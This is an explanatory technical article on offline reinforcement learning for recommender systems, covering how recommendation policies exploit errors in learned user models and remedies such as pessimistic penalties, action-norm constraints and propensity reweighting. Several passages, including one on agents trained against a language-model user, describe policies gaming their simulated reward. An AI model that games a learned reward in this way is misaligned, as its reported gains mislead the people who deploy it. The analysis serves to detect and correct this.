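# Recommender policies that exploit errors in learned user models, and the pessimistic and debiasing remedies

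## Training a recommendation policy on a learned model of users

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as videos, songs or products, to show to each user of a platform. Most recommenders use supervised learning. Engineers train a program on records of past responses to predict how a given user will respond to a given item, and the system shows the items with the highest predictions. An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next item based on what has happened so far.

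Training a recommendation policy by trial and error on real people is slow, and unpleasant for them, so researchers often train it on a user model instead. The user model is a separate program, fit to logs of past behavior, that predicts how a user will respond to an item. An item that the model overrates earns as much simulated reward as one that people really enjoy, so training can push the policy toward recommending overrated items.

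### Whole sessions, learned offline

Each recommendation changes the value of the ones that follow. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who likes dancing and enjoys one dance song but gets bored after dozens in a row. Delayed effects can also be good, as when a user doesn't buy an expensive product today but is left with the impression that the platform stocks quality goods, and so buys something later. Supervised methods treat recommendation as a one-off problem, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues note in *DARLR* (2025). Predicting only the next response misses both effects, which matter because a platform's income depends on whether people stay and come back.

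*State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2022) gives two objections to training a recommendation policy on live users: the policy can give users a bad experience early in learning, and most researchers have no access to live users. Logs, however, accumulate whenever a platform runs. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logged data alone, without new interaction with real users. The logging policy is the recommender that chose what users saw in the logs. On a large platform, it is usually a mixture of policies. For example, the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, the source of two of the standard datasets, runs 15 recommendation policies for different parts of its service.

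### One session in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a user watches three videos on a short-video app. She plays 90% of a cooking video and 60% of a football clip, then watches a comedy sketch and replays a fifth of it.

The *state* is the system's record of information about the user before each video. Huang and colleagues define it as a list of the items shown so far and the user's feedback on each. The list starts empty, and after two videos it contains the cooking video with feedback of 0.9 and the football clip with feedback of 0.6. Other systems add facts such as age and gender. The *action* is the choice of the next video. The *reward* is a number that scores the user's response, here the watch ratio (playing time divided by the video's length), so the session's rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 1.2. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next, which here mostly means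 adding the latest video and response to the record. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Textbooks call this structure a Markov decision process.

The quantity to maximize is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount γ sets how much later videos count in training. With γ = 0.9, the example session has a return of 0.9 + 0.54 + 0.97, or about 2.41. With γ = 0 only the first video counts, and with γ = 1 all three count fully, for a return of 2.7. At γ = 0.9, the thirtieth video in a session has about 5% of the weight of the first.

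A policy trained on a user model has two returns, which can differ. Its simulated return is the total reward it collects from the user model over a session. Its true return is the total reward it would collect from real users or, in most experiments, from a test environment that stands in for them.

### The pipeline

The logs form a table with one row per user, one column per item, and a response in each cell where the user encountered the item. Most cells are empty. The full logs of KuaiRand, one of the Kuaishou datasets, hold 322 million interactions but cover only about one in 2,700 possible user-video pairs.

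The user model fills in the rest of the table. The usual choice is DeepFM, a neural network that turns the identities and features of users and items into embeddings (lists of numbers) and predicts a response from them. One part captures simple combinations of features and another captures more complicated ones. Researchers train it on the observed cells by ordinary supervised learning and then have it predict every cell. Many train several copies and average their predictions; *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses five. The finished table typically stays fixed while the policy trains, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe it as a frozen look-up table. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) calls simulated environments of this kind "world models".

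Next comes the state tracker, which condenses recent history into a vector that the policy can use. A simple version appears in Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, the paper that introduced a method called DORL. For each of the last N recommendations, the tracker takes the item's embedding $e_{a_n}$, attaches the reward $\tilde r_n$, and averages the results:

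$$s_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=t-N+1}^{t} [\,e_{a_n} \oplus \tilde r_n\,]$$

The symbol ⊕ means joining two lists end to end. No real response exists during training, so the reward in this formula comes from the user model, with any adjustments the method makes. A wrong prediction therefore affects the next state as well as the score. The tracker's design seems to matter less than one might expect. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared five trackers on Kuaishou data in *EasyRL4Rec*, a code library for this kind of research, and found that the total reward per session ranged only from 18.6 to 19.1.

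The policy itself is commonly an actor-critic, a pair of networks that train together. The actor gives each candidate item a probability. The critic estimates the value of the current state, V(s), meaning the return still to come from that point. After each simulated response, the algorithm computes how far the outcome departed from the critic's estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic's estimates are 4.0 for the current state and 4.2 for the next, and the user model returns a reward of 0.6. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0.6 + 0.9 × 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.38. The outcome was better than the critic's estimate, so the update makes the actor more likely to choose that item in similar states. Because δ includes the discounted value of the next state, a recommendation with a modest reward of its own can still gain probability if it leads to a good state.

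Training a policy takes many recommendations. A run in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* lasts 100 rounds of about 10,000 simulated recommendations each, or roughly a million in total. This is feasible because querying the user model takes almost no compute.

Finally, researchers run the trained policy in a test environment built from data withheld from training. The policy recommends an item, the environment returns a reward, and the session continues until an exit rule ends it (usually because too many recent items were alike) or it reaches a cap, often 30 recommendations. On a live platform, real users would replace the test environment. Gao and colleagues' CIRS paper describes the process as a cycle in which each deployment produces new logs for the next user model.

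### The four datasets

A test environment needs responses to items that the logging policy would not have chosen. Ordinary logs contain few such responses, so most of the experiments use four unusual datasets.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, collected the responses of 1,411 Kuaishou users to 3,327 videos, covering 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs. They started with users and videos that already overlapped heavily, then changed the app's recommendation rule for 15 days to show these users the videos they had not watched. The remaining pairs are missing because some users had blocked certain authors. Researchers can train on a larger, sparser table that excludes all of these pairs, then use the small table to look up a real response to almost any recommendation. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) still uses the small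 table as ground truth. Gao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing videos for density biases the sample toward popular ones.

For about two weeks in 2022, Gao, Li and colleagues inserted random videos into the normal feeds of Kuaishou users without telling them (*KuaiRand*, 2022). Each time the app prepared a list of videos, there was a fixed probability, which the company has not disclosed, that it would replace one with a random draw from a pool of 7,583. Experiments with simulated users generally use the smaller release, KuaiRand-Pure, and count a click as the reward.

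The Yahoo!R3 music dataset comes from *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012). Users of Yahoo's internet radio service had already rated songs they chose themselves. The researchers asked 5,400 of them to rate ten more songs, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The self-chosen ratings are used for training and the random ones for testing.

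*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) introduced Coat, a small dataset with the same split. In a mock web shop, 290 paid online workers looked for the coat they most wanted to buy. Each then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 the researchers had picked at random.

| Dataset | Reward | Training data | Test data | Test pairs observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | Watch ratio | 7,176 users, 10,728 videos, 12,530,806 interactions | 1,411 users, 3,327 videos, 4,676,570 interactions | 99.6% |
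| KuaiRand-Pure | Click | 27,285 users, 7,551 videos, 1,436,609 interactions | 27,285 users, 7,583 videos, 1,186,059 interactions | about 0.6% |
| Yahoo!R3 | Rating, 1 to 5 | 15,400 users, 1,000 songs, 311,704 ratings | 5,400 users, 1,000 songs, 54,000 ratings | 1% |
| Coat | Rating, 1 to 5 | 290 users, 300 coats, 6,960 ratings | 290 users, 300 coats, 4,640 ratings | about 5% |

The last column matters for interpreting results because, outside KuaiRec, the random responses cover only a small part of the test table, and researchers have to predict the rest. Yu and colleagues do so with matrix factorization, which gives each user and each item a short vector and predicts the response from the product of the two. The "true" return on these datasets is therefore largely the output of a second model.

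### Three measures of a session

Traditional tests of recommenders compare a list of suggestions with a set of correct answers. A simulated session has no answer key, so researchers add up what the policy earns. *Cumulative reward* is the sum of all rewards in a session, without a discount. *Session length* is the number of recommendations before the session ends. *Per-step reward* is the first divided by the second, and it follows that

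$$\text{cumulative reward} = \text{per-step reward} \times \text{session length}$$

The three-video session above has a cumulative reward of 2.7, a length of 3 and a per-step reward of 0.9. Published figures are averages over many sessions, often 100, but the average cumulative reward is still close to the average per-step reward multiplied by the average length. On KuaiRec, Yu and colleagues report a per-step reward of 0.844 and an average length of 29.92 for one actor-critic policy. The product is close to 25.24, the cumulative reward in the same table. The measures remain standard, and *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction* (2025) reports all three. Cumulative rewards cannot be compared across datasets, because a five-point rating and a click are on different scales.

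Most of this research tries to maximize total reward, and splitting that total into reward per step and session length shows how a policy earned it. In the KuaiRec experiments of the DORL paper, Gao and colleagues tested UCB, a simple rule that favors items whose appeal might be high given the uncertainty about them. UCB earned 0.853 per step, but its sessions lasted only 4.2 steps, for a total of 3.6. A plain actor-critic policy trained on a DeepFM user model earned less per step, 0.770, but its sessions lasted 15.6 steps, for a total of 12.0.

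### Training directly on the logs

A recommendation policy can be trained without a user model. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes model-based methods, which estimate how the environment responds, from model-free methods, which learn a policy or the value of actions directly from experience. Offline, a model-free method divides the logs into sessions and learns only from those sessions.

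So far the model-based approach has done better in these test environments. In the DORL paper's KuaiRec experiments, four model-free methods averaged cumulative rewards between 2.1 and 4.7, while four methods with a user model averaged between 11.4 and 20.5. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) also reports a model-based advantage in session length and cumulative reward on three datasets. Gao and colleagues attribute their result to sparse logs, which give a model-free method few recorded sessions from which to learn what makes users leave, whereas a user model can generate as many practice sessions as training requires.

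Their KuaiRec figures fit that explanation. Model-free policies earned 0.68 to 0.91 per step in sessions of 3 to 5 steps, while policies trained on a user model earned 0.77 to 0.89 per step in sessions of 13 to 27. Session length therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in total reward. These results are much stronger evidence that training on a user model teaches a policy to avoid triggering the exit rule than that it improves the choice of individual items. Training on a user model does not always work, however. On Coat, Yu and colleagues found that the best policy trained on a user model earned 81.8 and the best trained on logs earned 29.0, but one algorithm ill-suited to choosing among separate items earned only 16.3 with the user model.

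Another alternative is to reweight the logged sessions so that those the new policy would be more likely to produce count for more. Each step contributes a factor, the new policy's probability of making that recommendation divided by the logging policy's, and the session's weight is the product of these factors. If the new policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to make each of ten recommendations, the session gets a weight of 1,024, and a handful of such sessions can dominate the estimate. Gao and colleagues, in the CIRS paper, note that a user model avoids this high variance but acknowledge that it introduces bias. Where the user model is wrong about an item, generating more practice sessions repeats the error instead of averaging it away.

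## How reinforcement learning finds the user model's errors

Any user model overrates some items and underrates others. If a policy chose items at random, these errors would roughly cancel. But training pushes the policy toward items with high predicted rewards, and overrated items are more common among those. The result is *user-model exploitation*, in which the policy raises its simulated return by choosing items or states whose value the user model overestimates.

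### Picking the highest of many estimates

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The errors in unbiased estimates average zero, but the highest estimate is probably highest partly because its error is positive. Suppose three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average.

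The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. It falls to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation. A recommender is worse off because it chooses among thousands of items, many of them about equally good.

Consider a catalog of 1,000 videos, each with a true average watch ratio of 0.5. The logs hold plenty of data on 900 popular videos, so the user model's errors on those are small, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 100 videos rarely appear in the logs, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.3. All the errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and average zero. The highest of 900 such draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 above it. The best-looking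 popular video and the best-looking rare video therefore score about

$$0.5 + 3.2 \times 0.05 = 0.66 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 2.5 \times 0.3 = 1.25$$

The policy picks a rare video whose value the user model overestimates by 0.75. Rare videos make up only a tenth of the catalog, but one of them almost always has the highest estimated value. Even if there were only ten rare videos, the highest estimate among them would be about 0.96 on average.

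So far the mistake doesn't harm users, because every video is equally good. But if one of the popular videos had a true watch ratio of 0.9, the user model would predict roughly 0.9, because it has plenty of data on that video. That is still well below 1.25, so the policy would pass over the best video in the catalog, and the watch ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.9.

A supervised recommender that shows the item with the highest prediction makes the same mistake. On a live platform, real users' responses to the rare video would be about 0.5 and the next round of training would lower the estimate, but offline training has no such correction.

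Reinforcement learning arrives at the rare video through many small updates. With a discount of γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 0.5 at every step, each state in a long session is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Suppose the critic starts out with exactly this figure. When the policy happens to try the rare video, the update signal is

$$\delta = 1.25 + 0.9 \times 5 - 5 = 0.75$$

which is exactly the user model's error. The update makes the policy more likely to choose the video again. The critic's estimates then rise to match the inflated rewards, and nothing in the simulation pulls them back to 5. Luck hardly matters here, since a run of a million simulated recommendations is enough to try each of the 1,000 videos a thousand times.

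The curse applies to whole policies as well as single items. Offline training looks for the policy with the highest estimated return, and *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the inflation of that estimate to the optimizer's curse. There are far more candidates among policies than among items, since the catalog allows about 10⁹⁰ possible sessions of 30 different videos. The inflation grows much more slowly than that number might suggest, because similar sessions share many videos and therefore many errors.

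### How errors spread through a session

An error about one video affects the rest of the session. The state tracker records a response of 1.25 that no real user gave, and the policy then chooses the next video as if the user had loved the last one.

Second, the critic builds its value estimates on other value estimates. If it overestimates a state by 0.75, it will overestimate the preceding state by 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the one before that by about 0.61. The policy can therefore learn to recommend a mediocre video because the video leads to a state with an inflated value. Gao and colleagues warn in the DORL paper that this compounding may make a recommender overestimate how much users like items that rarely appear in the logs.

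Their test environments do not allow an item to appear twice in a session. Under that rule, a policy trained on the 1,000-video catalog would recommend the 30 videos with the highest predictions. Nearly all of these are rare videos, which the model overrates by about 0.35 on average. Without discounting, the session has a simulated return of about 25 and a true return of 15.

A result called the telescoping lemma gives an exact account of the gap. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, state it for general offline reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues extend it to recommenders, where the reward itself is a prediction. The lemma uses a quantity called the mismatch, which measures how much the user model overstates the value of recommending item *a* in state *s*:

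$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r + \gamma V(\hat s')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here r̂ and ŝ′ are the reward and next state according to the user model, while r and s′ are the ones real users would produce. V is the return that the policy would truly collect from a given state onward. The mismatch therefore includes both the error in the immediate reward and the effect of landing in the wrong next state. For a policy π with simulated return J_sim and true return J_true, the lemma is

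$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

To see why, we can consider a session in which the user model supplies the first few responses and real users supply the rest. With no simulated responses, the expected return is the true return. Switching the first response from real to simulated changes the expected return by the mismatch at the first step, switching the second changes it by the discounted mismatch at the second step, and so on until the whole session is simulated. These changes add up to the gap between the simulated and true returns, because the intermediate returns cancel.

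The subscript "sim" matters most in practice because the average is over the states and items that the new policy visits in the simulation, and training steers the policy toward those where the mismatch is positive.

### Why accuracy on the logs does not limit the damage

Researchers usually check a user model by measuring its average error on held-out logged responses. That average weights each video's error by how often the logging policy showed the video. The telescoping lemma instead weights the error by how often the new policy chooses the video.

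Suppose the 100 rare videos account for 1% of logged views. The root-mean-square error on withheld views is then

$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.05^2 + 0.01 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.058$$

which is barely worse than the 0.05 for popular videos alone. The error on the video that the policy picks is 13 times larger. That video supplied about one in 10,000 of the logged views, and it is now the policy's first choice for everyone. If the logging policy never showed a video at all, its error has no effect whatsoever on the accuracy score.

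Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point about simulators in general in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A model that is 99% accurate on average can still fail on one crucial transition, and a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. They propose fitting the simulator to minimize the largest gap between simulated and true return that any policy could produce. Measuring that gap requires data from the real environment, which an offline recommender cannot collect on demand.

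More data of the same kind may not help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with a simple example. An outcome rises steadily as a treatment increases from 0 to 0.99, then falls to zero as the treatment reaches 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data with randomly assigned treatments. The line fits closely, with a mean squared error of at most about 2% of the squared peak outcome. But it keeps rising up to 1, so the analyst chooses a treatment of 1, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the peak and the true outcome is zero.

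They also simulated a realistic decision problem, assigning refugees to 43 locations to increase employment. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than random. Even so, models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees predicted employment gains of around 60% from the "optimal" assignments. The models were accurate and well calibrated by the usual tests. The problem has only one step, so errors cannot compound, and the whole 60% comes from selection.

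### Noise, exposure bias and missing mechanisms

The only errors in the 1,000-video example are random noise from having too few views of some videos. Noise is the easiest kind of error to detect. Researchers can train an ensemble, which is several copies of the user model with different random starting values or different samples of the logs. The copies will tend to disagree more about a video with five logged views than about one with 50,000. Penalizing predictions on which the copies disagree can make the policy less likely to recommend the rarely viewed videos.

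Exposure bias is different because it has a consistent direction. *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (Stavinova et al., 2022) describes two common forms: logs overrepresent popular items, and people interact more often with items they would rate highly. Suppose 20% of users are fans of a niche video and have an average watch ratio of 1.0, while everyone else averages 0.2. The true average is 0.36, but if fans account for 90% of the logged views because the platform has mostly shown the video to them, the logged average is 0.92. Collecting more views in the same way would not correct this error. A user model with good data on each person's tastes could correct for some of it, but a model that cannot identify the fans will lead the policy to recommend the video to everyone.

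An ensemble gives no warning about the niche video. Write the prediction of copy *k* as the true value plus a shared bias *b* plus that copy's own noise ε_k. The disagreement between copies *j* and *k* is

$$(\text{truth} + b + \varepsilon_j) - (\text{truth} + b + \varepsilon_k) = \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k$$

The models in the ensemble all learned from the same fans, so they share the same bias. They agree on roughly 0.92, which makes the ensemble appear confident despite the error. To detect the error, researchers need information about how the logs were produced. They can estimate each observation's propensity (the probability that it would appear in the logs) and reweight the data accordingly, or compare the predictions with responses to randomly chosen items.

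The third source of error is a mechanism the user model leaves out. The DeepFM user models in these experiments learn what Gao and colleagues call static interests, so their predictions depend on the user and the item but not on what the user has just watched. Such a model might correctly predict that someone will play 90% of a dance video, then predict 90% again for the tenth dance video in a row, when real users would be bored and some would have left.

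Randomly chosen items do not reveal that the model ignores boredom, because a random feed seldom contains ten dance videos in a row. Correcting for propensities does not reveal it either, since each prediction may be right on average. None of the models in an ensemble can represent boredom, so they will all predict 90%. Researchers have to compare predictions with real responses over whole sequences of similar items, and then add boredom to the model. This works only for mechanisms they have thought to look for.

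Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when models share a wrong assumption. They refitted their refugee models on 250 resampled versions of the training data and used the new models to evaluate the original assignments. For a regularized logistic regression, the refitted models predicted at least as large a false gain as the original. For two kinds of more flexible model, refitting reduced the false gains but did not reliably remove them.

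Their analysis also shows that noise can turn into shared bias. Most models use regularization, which keeps estimates close to a default value unless the data strongly support another. Suppose nearly all the refugees in the data went to one of two locations. The data cannot show whether a personal trait helps people find work everywhere or only there, so regularization attributes half the effect to each explanation. Every refitted model makes the same split, so the models agree closely but are all wrong about the other location. User models are regularized too, and their predictions for rare items may be wrong in the same stable way. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, even for errors that originally came from a shortage of data.

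### Evidence from trained policies

Some of the best direct evidence comes from Taobao, a Chinese online retailer. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a policy for the site's search engine without experimenting on customers. They ran a random policy on part of the live site, collected about 400 million records, and built a simulator from them. One part of the simulator generates customers and their search requests, and another predicts whether each customer will buy something, turn the page or leave. The policy outputs a list of numbers that controls how the engine ranks products, and it earns a reward of 1 when a customer buys something.

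The simulator passed reasonable checks, since its mix of customers and the purchase rates of different groups resembled those on the real site. But Shi and colleagues found that TRPO, a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm, could easily produce a policy that performed well in the simulator and poorly on the real site. The simulator was more accurate when the new policy resembled the old one, but such a policy offers little improvement.

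The natural fix is to penalize distance from the old policy, but in practice engineers often have no usable copy of it. Shi and colleagues noticed that most of the logged actions had a small norm, which is the length of the action when treated as a vector. Their *action norm constraint* therefore reduces the reward for unusually large actions:

$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho\,\max\{\lVert a\rVert - \mu,\ 0\}}$$

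The penalty begins at the threshold μ, and ρ controls its strength. The values used were μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so an action with a norm of 0.51 keeps two thirds of its reward. The method is crude because it reduces the reward for every large action, even if the simulator is accurate for that action.

On the live site, the constrained policy consistently produced more sales than the unconstrained one. In separate live comparisons with two supervised methods, 10.1% of the pages shown by the constrained policy led to a purchase, against 9.6% and 9.8% for the supervised methods. Both reinforcement learning policies trained in the same simulator, so the live difference between them is good evidence that unconstrained training had exploited the simulator's errors. But Shi and colleagues do not compare the unconstrained policy's simulated score with its live score, so the size of the inflation is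 unknown.

The Virtual Taobao experiments also showed that the method used to fit the simulator matters. Policies were trained in two simulators built from one day's data, then tested in simulators built from later data. The main version of Virtual Taobao learned the behavior of the customers and the search engine together. The other simulator only imitated logged customer responses, and its policy deteriorated faster, doing worse than random recommendations after a month.

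In the DORL experiments on KuaiRec, which used real watch ratios for comparison, the plain actor-critic policy scored 0.770 per recommendation. A policy that Gao and colleagues trained on the same user model, but with a penalty on uncertain predictions, scored 0.892. This difference would be expected if the plain policy had been choosing overrated videos with little data behind them. On KuaiRand, however, the figures were 0.431 and 0.437, so either exploitation did little harm there or the penalty failed to catch it. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes similar experiments by Jeunen and Goethals, in which pessimistic estimates consistently reduced the gap between a policy's predicted and actual performance.

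A plot of simulated against true return over the course of training would be even more convincing. Such plots are hard to produce for recommenders, partly because, as *RL4RS* (2021) notes, these policies are difficult to validate before deployment. Research on conversational agents comes closer by using a second simulator in place of real users. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) compared policies after 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues with a learned user model. With all five random seeds, the longer training led to worse results on a separate, hand-written simulator. The damage was limited, since the policies still succeeded in 94.0% of dialogues there after the longer training. Policies trained on the hand-written simulator did much worse when moved to the learned user model, where their success rate fell from 99.5% to 45.5%.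 Exploitation of learned user models is therefore a poor reason to return to hand-written ones.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports the same divergence in agents trained with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user gave nearly deterministic replies, the agent earned high rewards in training but got worse at working with other simulated users. More varied replies reduced the problem, which fits the mechanism because an agent can rely on a quirk only if it appears every time.

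Simulators can also be badly wrong about policies that never trained on them. *UserArena* (2026) took two ranking policies that a shopping platform had compared in a live experiment, and used eight simulators to predict the difference in click rates. The predictions ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real difference, and the closest was 71%. These errors existed before any policy had trained on the simulators.

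Other simulators have predicted live results well. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) simulated a new policy for asking people which musical artists they like. The simulated results were consistent with a live experiment on 134,000 users and with logs from 500,000 users after the launch. The new policy ranked artists with a separate click model, so it had not learned to score well in the simulator. The paper limits its conclusion to cases where the training data are varied and the new policy is "not radically different" from the ones that produced the logs. Reinforcement learning on a user model can easily violate the second condition, because the largest simulated gains are often where the logs have the least data.

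## Correcting exposure bias before fitting the user model

Exposure bias enters the user model through the logs, so researchers can try to correct it before any policy trains on the model. The right correction depends on why the logs include some user-item pairs and not others. *Popularity bias* is the overrepresentation of popular items, and *positivity bias* is the overrepresentation of items that users like. The two often occur together, and *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) confirms that high ratings are concentrated on popular items in four public datasets.

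### Why raw logs inflate ratings

The Yahoo!R3 music ratings show how strong positivity bias can be. Users gave five stars to 24.6% of the songs they chose to rate, but to only 2.6% of songs picked at random, as Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*.

Let $y_{u,i}$ be the rating that user *u* would give item *i*, and let $p_{u,i}$ be the propensity, the probability that this rating appears in the logs. With many users, the average logged rating of item *i* is close to

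$$\frac{\sum_u p_{u,i}\, y_{u,i}}{\sum_u p_{u,i}}$$

If every user has the same propensity, it cancels and the logged average is correct. Under positivity bias, users who would give high ratings have higher propensities, so the logged average is too high.

Popularity bias by itself does less direct damage. If the propensity depends only on the item, it cancels for each item separately. Less popular items have fewer ratings, which makes their predictions noisier.

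To study positivity bias in isolation, Huang and colleagues generated artificial ratings that roughly match Yahoo!R3. A user-item pair with a true rating of one star has a 2.9% chance of appearing in their logs, compared with 57.7% for a pair with a true rating of five stars. The true average rating is 1.82, but the average in the logs is 3.09. A user model fitted to such logs will greatly overestimate how many items people like.

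### Inverse propensity scoring

Ideally, researchers would fit the user model by minimizing its average error over all pairs of *N* users and *M* items:

$$L = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{u,i}$$

Here $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error on one pair, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. The logs reveal this error only for the pairs they contain, and a plain average over those pairs gives too much weight to the ones with high propensities. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each observed error by its propensity:

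$$L_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{logged}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{p_{u,i}}$$

A pair appears with probability $p_{u,i}$ and counts $1/p_{u,i}$ times when it does, so its average contribution is

$$p_{u,i}\times\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{p_{u,i}} = \delta_{u,i}$$

The IPS loss equals the ideal loss on average, provided the propensities are correct and none is zero. If the platform never shows a video to some group of users, reweighting cannot recover their responses to it.

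The same weighting works for a simple average. Take the niche video from the previous section, which 200 fans would watch in full and 800 other people would watch for 20% of its length. Suppose each fan has a propensity of 0.45 and everyone else has a propensity of 0.0125. The logs will contain about 90 views by fans and 10 by others, for an average watch ratio of 0.92. IPS gives each fan's view a weight of 1/0.45 and each other view a weight of 80:

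$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{90\times 1.0}{0.45}+\frac{10\times 0.2}{0.0125}\right) = \frac{200+160}{1000} = 0.36$$

This is the true average.

The weakness of IPS is its variance. Suppose 100 of the non-fans have a propensity of only 0.001. In about nine samples out of ten, none of them appears in the logs and the estimate is around 0.34. When one does appear, its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to 0.54. The estimate is still correct on average, but an individual estimate can be far off, and researchers usually have only one set of logs.

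There are two common ways to limit the variance. Self-normalized IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs. In the example, this brings the two possible estimates much closer together, to about 0.38 and 0.28. Clipping sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.01, the rare viewer's weight falls from 1,000 to 100, and the estimates become 0.34 and 0.36. Both methods lower the variance but introduce a small bias.

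Propensities also matter for testing a user model. *Recommendations as Treatments* compares two artificial sets of movie-rating predictions. One wrongly gives five stars to some one-star movies, and the other does so to the same number of four-star movies. The first is worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. But on simulated logs with positivity bias, the unweighted errors were 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, because the one-star movies rarely appeared. The IPS estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

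### Estimating the propensities

A platform that picks items at random with known probabilities can record those probabilities, called propensities. When users choose items for themselves, researchers have to estimate the propensities. *Recommendations as Treatments* describes two methods, one of which is logistic regression. It predicts whether a user-item pair will appear in the logs from features such as the user's age and whether the shop promoted the item. This method doesn't need ratings of randomly chosen items, but it misses any influence that the features don't capture.

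The other method, naive Bayes, assumes that the propensity depends only on the rating:

$$P(\text{logged}\mid y) = \frac{P(y\mid\text{logged})\,P(\text{logged})}{P(y)}$$

In Yahoo!R3, about 2% of all pairs appear in the training logs, so the estimated propensity of a five-star pair is 0.246 × 0.02 / 0.026, or about 19%. The denominator, *P(y)*, is the share of all pairs with rating *y*, and estimating it requires a small sample of ratings on random items.

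Propensity estimates do not have to be perfect, although an estimate of half the true value doubles the weight of that user-item pair. *Recommendations as Treatments* tested IPS with increasingly poor naive Bayes estimates on partly artificial movie data, and IPS always evaluated predictions at least as accurately as the unweighted average did. The paper's analysis also suggests that overestimating very small propensities can help, because the fall in variance may outweigh the added bias.

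But a wrong assumption about what drives exposure can make IPS worse than no correction. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of propensity. The table gives the mean squared error on randomly chosen items, with the same training procedure throughout.

| Propensity depends on | Yahoo!R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no correction) | 1.834 | 1.204 |
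| Item | 1.906 | 1.192 |
| Rating | 0.976 | 1.172 |
| Item and rating | 0.963 | 1.102 |

Correcting only for popularity made the Yahoo!R3 predictions slightly worse. This fits the formula for the logged average, because popularity alone does not distort an item's average, but weighting by it adds variance. Using both factors worked best on both datasets, although it requires much more data. Yahoo!R3 has 5,000 combinations of song and rating, and the researchers set aside only about 2,700 random ratings for estimating propensities. They had to add a small constant to each count so that empty combinations did not produce extreme weights.

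The large improvement on Yahoo!R3 may exaggerate how much a policy would benefit. Rating-based propensities reweight the logs so that their mix of ratings matches that of the random sample, which lowers predictions overall. If every prediction fell by one star, the error could shrink a lot, but the same song would still have the highest prediction.

### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines IPS with imputation, which means filling in the missing values with a model's guesses. It starts from a guess $\hat e_{u,i}$ of the error on every pair and then uses IPS only to correct the guesses:

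$$L_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat e_{u,i} + \frac{o_{u,i}\,(\delta_{u,i}-\hat e_{u,i})}{p_{u,i}}\right]$$

Here $o_{u,i}$ is 1 if the pair is in the logs and 0 otherwise. The result is correct on average if either the propensities or the guesses are correct, which explains the name.

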